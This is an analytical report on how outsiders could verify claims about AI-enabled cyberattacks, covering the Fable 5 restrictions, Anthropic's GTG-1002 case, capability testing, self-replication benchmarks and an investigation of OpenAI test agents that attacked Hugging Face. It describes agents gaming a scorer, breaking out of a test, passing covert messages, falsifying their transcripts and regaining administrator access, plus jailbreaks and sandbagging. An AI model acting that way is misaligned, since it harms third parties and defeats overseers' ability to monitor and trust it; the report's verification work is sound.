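On 26 June Lutnick allowed roughly 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories to use Mythos 5 again. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he cited "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. The public version, Fable 5, stayed restricted until 30 June, when Lutnick lifted the controls on both models but reserved the right to reconsider. He said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Anthropic restored public access on 1 July.

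By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

Anthropic reported that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published those tests. If its researchers thought so highly of the old safeguards, it is hard to see a technical need for the order. They may have had concerns that Anthropic did not mention, or the department may have cared more about the company's other promises. Without the test results and the department's criteria for lifting the order, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic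 had removed a serious danger.

### Capability claims and event claims

The government's case rested on what Fable 5 could do. Neither Sacks's post nor Lutnick's letter, as journalists reported them, described an attack that had already happened. "Fable 5 can help someone break into a bank" is a capability claim, which tests of the model could settle. As in the blackout example, those tests could not settle an event claim such as "someone used Fable 5 to break into a bank on Thursday."

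If officials had claimed that a foreign intelligence service was already using Fable 5 in an attack, Anthropic's records would have been important evidence. The company required customer data for this model to be kept for 30 days, and the model had been public for only three days before the shutdown, so records from that whole period should still have existed. Investigators would have needed other evidence to link an account to a foreign government.

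Capability claims are easier to check in one respect, because another team can repeat the test with the same model version and prompts. But they are much harder to disprove, because someone might later find a better jailbreak. This makes them convenient for a government that wants to keep an order in force.

### What a verifier could have settled within days

With Amazon's prompts and access to the same version of Fable 5, a verifier could probably have reproduced the jailbreak within hours. It could then have given the same tasks to other models. Anthropic did this and found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its older and weaker Haiku 4.5.

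If those results are right, blocking Fable 5 did little to keep this capability from a foreign intelligence service, which could have got the same help from Kimi. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome. An outside team could have repeated the comparison over the first weekend.

The comparison would not have shown how much more an attacker could do with the jailbreak. Amazon's researchers demonstrated some uses, but a skilled attacker might have found worse ones. A verifier would have needed to spend several days trying to extend the technique to more dangerous tasks. Mythos 5 would have helped with this testing because it has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards. If Mythos 5 could complete an attack that the jailbroken Fable 5 still refused, Fable 5's remaining safeguards were probably working.

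The verifier could also have tested the repair once Anthropic had built it. Even with a 99 percent block rate, attackers can try again. If exactly one attempt in 100 succeeded and each attempt was independent, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic said the few answers that were not blocked lacked enough detail to help an attacker. A verifier should have checked the content of those answers as well as their number.

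An agreed scale would have made the results easier to report. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much capability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to turn into an attack, and how easy they are to find. By Anthropic's own description, Amazon's jailbreak would score low for added capability. It might score high for ease of discovery, because asking a model to fix code is an obvious request. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so a verifier that adopted it unchanged would be judging those companies by standards they had written themselves.

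None of these tests could have determined whether the risk justified the order. That depended partly on what foreign intelligence services intended and how vulnerable American networks were, and the government may have had secret information about both. It also depended on how much harm to accept in return for reducing the risk, and officials who accepted every test result could still disagree about that. The order withdrew a model that, by Anthropic's count, was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and it took a tool away from people defending computer systems.

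A verifier could at least have told the government whether a milder measure would work. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States lacks proportionate remedies for security problems in frontier models. One option in June was to block all requests to find or fix security flaws until Anthropic had trained the new classifier, and leave the rest of Fable 5 available. Testers could have tried Amazon's prompts against that temporary block before the government decided whether to shut down the whole model.

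## Two claims of AI-driven attacks, checked against measured capability

A model cannot have carried out an attack that was beyond its ability, so capability tests can count against some claims about events. Two claims from 2025 show how far this helps. Anthropic announced that its own model had done most of the work in a spying campaign, and a paper from MIT Sloan School of Management and the company Safe Security attributed about 80 percent of ransomware attacks to AI. (Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.)

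### Anthropic's report on GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, a tool that lets its Claude models write and run programs. It investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them, and published its findings in November as *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The attackers, whom Anthropic named GTG-1002, had targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

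The attackers chose each target themselves. They presented the work to Claude as defensive testing and split it into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then mapped the target's systems, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. Most of the tools were open-source ones that human hackers also use.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points per target, such as approving the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, or deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

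The percentage depends on what one counts. The person's share of working time in that example was between 1 and 14 percent, though people may have made all the critical decisions. Anthropic inferred its figure from the volume, speed and pattern of requests, but did not publish a calculation. A verifier could accept that Claude did most of the work without concluding that it directed the attack. People directed this attack, although it was attributed to AI, and stopping it did not require shutting down a rogue model.

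Anthropic also said with "high confidence" that the group was sponsored by the Chinese state. It published no evidence for that attribution.

### What outsiders could check

Security companies that report an attack usually publish indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses the attackers used and digital fingerprints of their files, so other organizations can search their own systems for them. *Anthropic's AI Attack Story* correctly objects that Anthropic published none of these, nor any sample commands or logs. Anthropic also left out the victims' names and the version of Claude. But it shared information with the authorities and some affected organizations, so a few people outside the company may have seen much better evidence than the public did.

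The published evidence was mostly about speed. Anthropic first claimed in its shorter summary that Claude made thousands of requests per second. A day later, it corrected this to thousands of requests in total, "often multiple per second". That is still too fast for a person typing, but a simple script can run a network scanner just as quickly. To rule out a script, a verifier would need Anthropic's transcripts.

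A verifier would need evidence beyond the transcripts, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, claiming to have passwords that turned out not to work. It also wrote the attackers' records of the campaign. If Claude claimed in a transcript to have obtained an administrator's password, a verifier would have to check the victim's login records to see whether anyone had logged in with it. Anthropic said it had validated the successful intrusions but did not explain how.

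Anthropic's two accounts differ slightly. In the full report, the attackers claimed to work for security firms, while in the summary they told Claude that it worked for one. The difference hardly matters to the overall claim, but a transcript would quickly resolve it.

Anthropic's incentives were mixed. A company gains little by inventing misuse of its own product, which makes the basic story more believable. But Anthropic recommended AI for cyber defence in the same report, and being first to find such a campaign brings attention. Anthropic also used Claude extensively to analyse the evidence, so an independent verifier would want to repeat at least part of that analysis without Claude.

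Banning the accounts may not have ended the danger. Anthropic found signs that the attackers had passed their access to other teams, who could have stayed inside the victims' networks without using Claude. A verifier would have to ask the victims whether those teams had left.

### How the ransomware paper reached 80 percent

Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, reported that AI-enabled groups were behind 2,272 of 2,811 recorded ransomware attacks, or 80.83 percent. They labelled whole groups as AI users and counted all their attacks, without examining each attack for signs of AI, so a gang that had used a chatbot once to improve an email would have had all its attacks counted.

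The total of 2,811 attacks also appears to cover only ten ransomware groups. The figure of 2,272 is the sum of the attacks by eight groups. A later table in the paper gives yearly counts for those eight and two others, Play and Medusa, and the ten counts for 2024 add up to exactly 2,811. If so, 80.83 percent is just the eight groups' share of the attacks by all ten. Even if the eight had used AI in every attack, that percentage wouldn't show how common AI use is in ransomware attacks generally.

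The evidence for the labels was poor too. For several of the largest groups, the MIT-linked report cited advisories from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. *Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025) points out that none of those advisories mentions AI. For Akira, which contributed 314 attacks, the report cited a web page whose title described the group as "poised to" launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, but the attacks it counted happened in 2024. The report also gave WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered malware, although both date from 2017 and spread automatically by exploiting known flaws.

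The paper appeared in April 2025. The trade press was still repeating the number in September, when Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that it came from comprehensive real-world data. Criticism did not peak until late October. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many of the groups, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". MIT Sloan then took it down and posted a note that it was being updated, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Siegel replied that the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware is growing and that someone should find a way to measure it.

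He may be right about both. The critics showed that the figure had no basis, but not that criminals avoid AI. Gooding quotes an incident response manager who had never seen an AI ransomware attack, but people in that job mostly see the victim's side, where an email written by a chatbot looks much like any other. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did find criminals using AI for phishing emails and cloned voices. The share of ransomware attacks that involve AI is unknown and depends heavily on what counts as involvement.

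Safe Security, which employed two of the four authors, sells an AI-based product for measuring cyber risk, and the paper urged companies to adopt AI to manage that risk. MIT's name probably made readers less suspicious of the paper than they would have been of an advertisement. For six months, a minister seeking emergency powers could have cited the figure in good faith. A verifier with no special access could have rejected it in an afternoon by adding up two columns and checking the footnotes.

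### Comparing a claim with test results

When a claim survives that kind of reading, a verifier can compare it with what AI models could do at the time:

1. Identify the model, its version and the date of the event.
2. Break the event into tasks, and note which of them people did.
3. Find test results on similar tasks, for the same model or one of about the same age.
4. Compare the two, allowing for differences in tools, defences, human help and the number of attempts.

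The ransomware paper fails at the first step because it does not connect any individual attack to a model. Checking the attacks against measured capability would not have helped much anyway, because any recent chatbot can write a phishing email, so almost every attack would have counted as possible.

The GTG-1002 claim can be checked more fully. The exact model isn't identified, but the campaign took place around September 2025, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models from that period. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the best models completed about half of the cyber tasks meant for someone with less than a year's experience. One model completed some tasks that normally require a decade of experience. But models still struggled with attacks that required success at several stages in a row. AISI published results for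 the first three of nine goals on a simulated network, and success rates on the second and third were low.

Another measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from about the time of GTG-1002, a horizon of 16 minutes at 80 percent reliability. This figure is not comparable with the one to four hours that Claude worked between human reviews, because it measures an expert's time, while the hours are Claude's running time, much of which may have gone on scanning or failed attempts.

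The detailed account in the body of Anthropic's report fits these test results from the time. People reviewed Claude's work at each major stage and could discard invented passwords, and the attacks apparently failed against most targets. The attackers did not need anything close to 80 percent reliability. If an attack has a 10 percent chance of working on each of 30 independent targets, the attackers should expect about three successes and have a 96 percent chance of at least one. The results would cast doubt on a claim that Claude had reliably broken into large companies from start to finish on its own. The summary's description of an attack "without substantial human intervention" is harder to support than the detailed account.

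AISI's later results are more dramatic, but they are for newer models. Its main test is a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network built for practice attacks. The attacker must steal data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, which include stealing passwords, moving from machine to machine and taking software apart to see how it works. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

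In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

The results show that AI agents can string together the kinds of steps that Anthropic described in its report. But none of these models existed in September 2025, and what Mythos Preview could do in April 2026 is weak evidence about what an older Claude did seven months earlier.

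### Why a failure counts for more than a pass

Suppose a minister claims that Model X broke into a bank's network without human help. Before any testing, the verifier gives the claim a 30 percent chance of being true. If it is false, there is still a 60 percent chance that Model X could have done such a thing. The test detects 95 percent of capable models, and incapable models never pass. (All these numbers are invented.)

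Imagine 1,000 claims like this one:

- In the 300 true cases the model must be capable, so 285 models pass and 15 fail.
- In the 700 false cases, 420 models are capable. Of these, 399 pass and 21 fail. The other 280 models are not capable and also fail, which makes 301 failures.

The claim is true for 285 of the 684 models that pass (42 percent) and for 15 of the 316 that fail (5 percent). A pass therefore raises the verifier's estimate that the claim is true from 30 percent to 42 percent, while a failure lowers it to 5 percent.

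The general rule is that the odds after the test equal the odds before it, multiplied by

P(result | claim true) / P(result | claim false).

For a pass this ratio is 0.95 / 0.57, or about 1.7. For a failure it is 0.05 / 0.43, or about 0.12, which divides the odds by more than eight.

The size of the gap depends on the assumptions:

| | Chance the claim is true after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
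| Original numbers | 42% | 5% |
| Test detects only 70% of capable models | 42% | 18% |
| Model X is 95% likely to be capable even if the claim is false | 31% | 18% |

Careless testing makes a failure much less informative but does not change the value of a pass. The last row is closer to the situation with the strongest models of 2026. In that row, nearly every suspected model is capable of the claimed attack, so a pass adds one percentage point and more than nine in ten tests end in a pass.

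A failure also counts only against the claim as the minister stated it. Even if Model X cannot break into the bank alone, a person might have used it to do most of the work, as GTG-1002 reportedly used Claude.

PromptLock is a real case in which a capability test would have misled people, because it would have confirmed that the software worked even though there had been no attack. The security company ESET believed it had found the first AI-powered ransomware in criminal use. Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project* explains that university researchers had built it as a prototype. PromptLock used an OpenAI model, running on the local machine, to write malicious scripts as it ran. OpenAI could not have cleared up the confusion with transcripts, because the model never contacted its servers.

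Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports a similar observation from sceptics that no cyber catastrophe followed the launch of GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on many cyber tests. The tests may still be accurate, since an attack requires a motive as well as capability.

The same point affects the 30 percent the verifier started with. *Beyond the Hype*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that cybercriminals tend to innovate when they have to. A gang that can buy working passwords cheaply has little reason to build an AI agent, however capable the agent would be. A verifier should therefore start with a lower number for an ordinary ransomware attack than for a campaign against 30 organizations at once, where a shortage of skilled people might hold the attackers back.

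### Claims that a model has copied itself

A government might instead claim that a model has escaped and is spreading across the internet. AISI's RepliBench tests four abilities a model would need for this: obtaining its own weights, obtaining computing power, installing itself on it and continuing to run. The tasks include passing a bank's identity checks and renting machines from a cloud provider.

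AISI found that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 of these tasks. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. AISI nevertheless thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. They did best at early stages, such as getting money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on that computing power and staying there. The tasks were simplified, and a real escape would also have to go unnoticed.

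A model can have a high average success rate across the stages and still be unlikely to complete the whole sequence. With a 60 percent chance at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four in only 13 percent of attempts. So a claim in summer 2025 that a model had copied itself around the world without help would have deserved a lot of doubt.

That conclusion does not carry over to late 2026, because models have improved. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. A verifier would need fresh results for the model in question. If the model failed the tests, that could rule out an unaided escape. But a person could still have copied the weights and started hundreds of copies on rented machines, which would require none of the tested skills from the model.

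### Where the tests fall short

Tests can understate what a model can do. Results depend heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. AISI raised a leading model's score on its cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points after two weeks of work on one scaffold, and attackers who spend months on a scaffold might do better still. Results also depend on the limit on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI calculates its time horizons with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time, but it allows up to 100 million on its ranges. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens.

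Ten failed attempts are also too few for a verifier to conclude that the model could not have carried out the attack. A model that succeeds 10 percent of the time will fail ten times in a row about 35 percent of the time, and an attacker who used it on 30 targets would probably succeed at least once.

Capability can also differ between versions of a model that share a name. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10. With so few attempts, some of that gain could be luck, but the newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes that range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In a case like the blackout, a verifier that tested the version from a month earlier could wrongly rule the model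 out.

The ranges can also make attacks look easier than they are. They have no active defenders, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The attacker on a range also starts with access to the network, which may be the hardest thing to get in a real attack. Passing The Last Ones is therefore weak evidence that a model could break into a bank.

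Some models can sometimes tell a test from real use, so they might sandbag, or deliberately do badly on the test. AISI found that models can do this when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors, but had not caught any model doing it unprompted. The risk is greater in an investigation than in routine testing, because anyone who trained a secret loyalty into Model X could also train it to fail hacking tests. White-box access might reveal this. AISI's probes of internal activity worked well on small models, but were less accurate on a larger model doing a complicated task.

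Some of the tests are also too easy to measure the most capable models. The longest task in AISI's main cyber suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

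AISI is building harder ranges with active defences. These would make the capability check useful again for claims about well-protected targets such as banks, where a model could still plausibly fail. When the target is a poorly defended company, the strongest models will nearly always pass, so a verifier may as well skip the test and examine transcripts and login records instead.

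## The METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This was a rogue-AI event because nobody had told the agents to attack anyone and OpenAI took a week to find out that they had. OpenAI then let three outside researchers study the agents' transcripts. Their investigation shows that a verifier could learn a lot from a cooperative developer but would depend heavily on it.

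### What the agents did

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure the hacking ability of two models. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw, working alone and without internet access. About 95 percent of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking.

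Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, trace much of the trouble to broken tasks. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the targets could not be broken into through the specified flaw, so agents with those targets looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave notes for one another in a shared store of software packages. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the store as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files.

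The agents soon worked out how to produce a correct answer without doing the task. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained that way. They wanted to know how the scorer worked and thought they might find clues at Hugging Face. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and roughly 700 agents eventually joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code inside Hugging Face's production systems, gained administrator-level access to some of those systems and copied four private code repositories.

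Early accounts, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, described a plan to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and concluded that about 60 were mainly searching for information about the scorer, while about 30 were mainly searching for solutions or other agents' runs. They did not have time to check these classifications carefully. The agents' goal affects the remedy, because hiding the solutions better would not have stopped an agent searching for information about the scorer.

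### What each party knew, and when

OpenAI had warning signs for two months before the attack. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note in the package store asking for a missing file. By 26 May agents were using the store to reach the internet, and around then an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and going online without permission. On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders worked out that the agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

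The store crashed under the agents' traffic late on 4 July. Responders then discovered the administrator-level break-in and rebuilt the store, and testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand why the message board mattered.

An outsider could have established almost nothing at this stage. Agents had used other people's exposed credentials to create pages on Hugging Face on 26 May, so Hugging Face may have held a few traces, but these would have looked like ordinary misuse of stolen passwords. OpenAI held the rest of the evidence. A verifier would have learned of the incident only if OpenAI had reported a problem that its own responders did not consider serious enough to stop a test.

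Once the attack began on 11 July, Hugging Face's logs would have been enough to show that somebody had broken in. The company later counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. That is about five a minute, which suggests software but not necessarily an AI model.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the intruder had affected its data.

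On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to agents that had broken into its infrastructure. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. Its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. By comparing their records, the two companies connected the cases in less than a day.

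A verifier might have done this sooner. OpenAI's report does not say when Hugging Face first noticed the server's name. If the name was in the logs Hugging Face had examined by 16 July, a verifier with access to them could have asked OpenAI about it four days earlier. The name would have been a lead rather than proof, since a human hacker could have routed an attack through OpenAI's server.

OpenAI said publicly on 21 July that its agents were responsible for the attack. Outsiders could then be fairly confident that this was true, because companies have little reason to confess falsely to such an attack and Hugging Face's evidence was consistent with OpenAI's account.

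It was much harder to tell whether the danger was continuing. OpenAI did not report that it had shut down the internal model's family until 23 July, and it found one more version running on 29 July. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model had found keys that the earlier agents left behind and used them to regain administrator rights. Nobody outside the company could have known on 21 July whether it had contained its agents.

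OpenAI and the outside investigators published their detailed reports on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. If a government had restricted OpenAI's models on 21 July with a seven-day order, the order would have expired on 28 July, a day before the investigators and OpenAI agreed on terms. By then, a verifier could have confirmed that the attack was real and that OpenAI's agents had carried it out, but it would have had little more than OpenAI's word that the agents had stopped.

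### How the investigation worked

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and by 16 August they had spent six days there. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and analysed about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the message board.

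The agreement limited them to seven questions:

- which models took part;
- what instructions the agents had;
- what the agents did, and in what order;
- how they reasoned;
- whether they took steps to conceal their actions;
- whether they worked together;
- whether ExploitGym itself contributed to their behaviour.

The first six questions resemble ones that METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the last one, which could shift some of the blame from the model to the test. The investigators concluded that the impossible tasks contributed.

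OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, from 26 June to 13 July. It chose the start date because a model first gained administrator rights over the package store then, and the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day. This period left out the message boards of May and, more seriously, the break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. The scope also excluded the agents' attacks on unrelated targets, how training had produced their behaviour, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs.

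The report therefore provides strong evidence about whether the attack happened, whether AI caused it and which models were involved, but it does not establish whether the danger was over.

The cut-off date also weakened some of the evidence within the period. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to the system that held the message board, so they could have edited or deleted messages before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues thought this unlikely, since earlier attempts had failed and the agents had little reason to try. But the investigators could not check, because they had no transcripts from those last days.

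### Checking for missing transcripts

OpenAI chose which transcripts to give the investigators. On the first visit it provided about 80 and then about 200 more, which staff had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators found a way to test how complete this set was.

The message board and the transcripts recorded the same events separately, so any message an agent posted should appear both on the board and in that agent's transcript. The investigators drew 100 messages from the board at random and identified 15 that concerned Hugging Face. They could match only three of the 15 to the transcripts they had. This suggested that those transcripts covered about 20 percent of the attack, though with such a small sample the true share could be anywhere from about 5 to nearly 50 percent. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated roughly 30 percent.

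OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time staff used one simple search for any agent that had used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and identified a likely author for six more. Given the sample size, the true share of messages they could match to an author could be as low as about 95 percent. Some transcripts had gaps, so the investigators estimated that they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

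The extra data changed the findings, because the investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified some of their own records. If they had published after the first two visits, they would have missed this, although their report would have warned readers that the data was incomplete.

OpenAI supplied both records, so the investigators would not have noticed an agent that was missing from both. They found no sign that OpenAI had removed anything, and OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted. With a less trustworthy developer, a verifier could instead draw a random sample of the intruder's actions from the victim's logs and look for each one in the developer's transcripts. To hide an agent, the developer would then have to alter records it did not control.

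### Records that the agents had falsified

In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or just over 7 percent, an agent had arranged for its transcript to show something other than what happened. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the search missed some cases the investigators already knew about.

The entries they found were small and fairly obvious experiments. The agents aimed to fool the automated scorer, and there was little sign that they were trying to deceive people. Many also aimed to erase things they had done earlier, but the investigators found none that succeeded before 13 July. The investigators acknowledged that a fully successful falsification might leave no trace in the transcript, but thought this unlikely because they would have expected to see some partly successful attempts too.

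So the falsified entries probably did not change the conclusions about Hugging Face. But they give a verifier another reason, besides the invented passwords in the GTG-1002 case, to check transcripts against the victim's logs. Where the two conflict, the verifier should normally believe the victim's logs, provided the agent could not have changed them. Developers could help by recording each agent's actions in a second log, on a system that agents cannot reach.

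### Dependence on staff and goodwill

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They had to ask for datasets and rely on OpenAI's researchers to explain how staff had assembled them. They also could not run the internal model that had done most of the damage, because OpenAI had encrypted it and restricted access to it after the attack. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented anyone outside OpenAI from testing whether the model would behave the same way again. A verifier would need a secure place to run such a model.

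METR took no payment for the work. Donations fund it, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, though it accepts access and computing credits from the companies it evaluates. It was still under pressure because it needs developers to invite it to future investigations. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew their report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents, and that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions.

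The investigators deserve credit for admitting this, but a reader cannot tell which judgments it affected. OpenAI commented on several drafts in August, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. A body with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

OpenAI's employees may have had more to lose than the investigators. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for, in its words, violating policies on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders.

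All three dismissed employees had been closely involved with the METR report, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Even if OpenAI's explanation is correct, the dismissals could make employees more cautious in the next investigation. Nine helpful researchers saved the investigators a great deal of time. A verifier seeking the same help from a reluctant company would need to protect the people who talked to it.

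### Analysis by a model that took part in the attack

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A person reading full time would need about a week to read one million, so even if the 1,300 transcripts had averaged only one million each, one reader would have needed about 25 years. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices. They had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI.

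This made them dependent on OpenAI in several ways. OpenAI had to raise the limit on how much text they could process per minute, eventually to ten times the original level, and switch off the filters that stopped the model from discussing hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation.

The analysis agents made plenty of ordinary mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless label, and the analysis agent didn't say plainly that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious,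 partly because other agents had approved it.

Wijk and colleagues saw no clear case of the model lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have caught one. They checked samples by hand but still had to take much of the analysis on trust. A person can confirm that a message exists or that a transcript contains a certain sentence. Confirming that none of the more than a thousand agents tried to deceive a human is much harder, because it depends on the model having noticed every attempt.

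A verifier could reduce this problem by repeating the important searches with another company's model. If OpenAI objected to sending its data to a competitor, the verifier could run an open-weight model on its own machines, though that model might be less capable. The verifier could also test the analysis model by hiding transcripts of misconduct, written by the investigators, among the real ones. If the model found 18 of 20 planted transcripts, the verifier could have some confidence that it hadn't missed much real misconduct, but not if it found only five.

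The investigators said they could not have done anything similar in the time available without AI. That seems right, and any verifier that has to report within days will face the same choice between using AI and doing a more limited investigation.

### Criticism and OpenAI's response

OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It said that its newer monitoring system, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The investigators' terms did not let them assess OpenAI's repairs, so this claim rests on the company's word. OpenAI also promised that staff would normally pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a severe alert was false. This rule might well have stopped the run that triggered the alert on 27 June.

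California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took a much harsher view. The state sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes him as calling the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". He blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. The METR report can support only part of that case, because it documents what the agents did in one week of July. The investigators were not allowed to examine whether those actions were part of a wider pattern or whether OpenAI had managed the agents badly.

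Other critics focus on the relationship between companies and evaluators. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power and possible conflicts of interest, with no common rules to limit either. Wijk and colleagues were more positive about their own experience, saying that OpenAI had been very forthcoming and calling the exercise an excellent precedent.

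Both views are reasonable. OpenAI gave the outside investigators far more than it had to, and kept supplying data after they said their evidence was incomplete. But OpenAI also decided what they could ask, and a company with more to hide could have set a narrower period or not invited them back.

### Who controls publication

METR's publication terms varied widely during 2026. In June, METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff before it could release its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A separate pilot inside OpenAI, from 21 July to 11 August, produced a 61-page report for the company but only a broad summary for the public. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The Hugging Face terms were better than either because they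 let the investigators describe the agreement and say whether redactions mattered.

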